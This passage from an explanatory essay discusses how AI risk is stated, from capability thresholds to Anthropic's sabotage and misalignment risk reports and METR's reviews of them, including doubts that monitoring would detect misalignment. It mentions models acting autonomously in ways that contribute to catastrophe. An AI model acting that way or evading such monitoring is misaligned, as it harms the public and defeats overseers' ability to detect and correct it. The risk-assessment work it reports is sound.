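Above all, Kent recommended that people agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment. In a loose precedent, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent could find no calculation to support this figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe suspected that Compton had made it up on the spot.

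AI developers also set limits in advance, but they usually base them on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Someone who puts P(doom) at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can agree that a model able to do most of an AI researcher's work needs better security, and they can test whether a model has reached that level. The choice of threshold still depends partly on how dangerous the people setting it think such a model would be.

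The tests can also become less useful as models improve. According to a news report on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached the threshold for extra safeguards against automated research. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer detected further improvements.

Anthropic describes the remaining risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". One of the two internal reviewers was Evan Hubinger, whose P(doom) for the next decade is above 10%. The two estimates are compatible because the report covered the models in use in the summer of 2025, while his figure covers whatever people build by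 2036.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can tell that the company thinks the risk has risen, but not whether it has doubled or grown a hundredfold. Since Khan can call 15% optimistic, "low" could cover a wide range of probabilities.

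A grade has one advantage over a bare percentage because it comes with a long written argument that outsiders can examine. METR has examined such arguments several times. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support the company's February 2026 claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In October 2026 METR reviewed the "low" grade for misalignment. Its best guess was that the grade was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

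This comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for than any P(doom) does, because METR could say which parts of the reasoning it accepted and which it didn't. The public could check less, since METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the published version. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It agreed with the grade mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If so, the risk could stop being low with the next model, even if the safeguards work as well as they do now.
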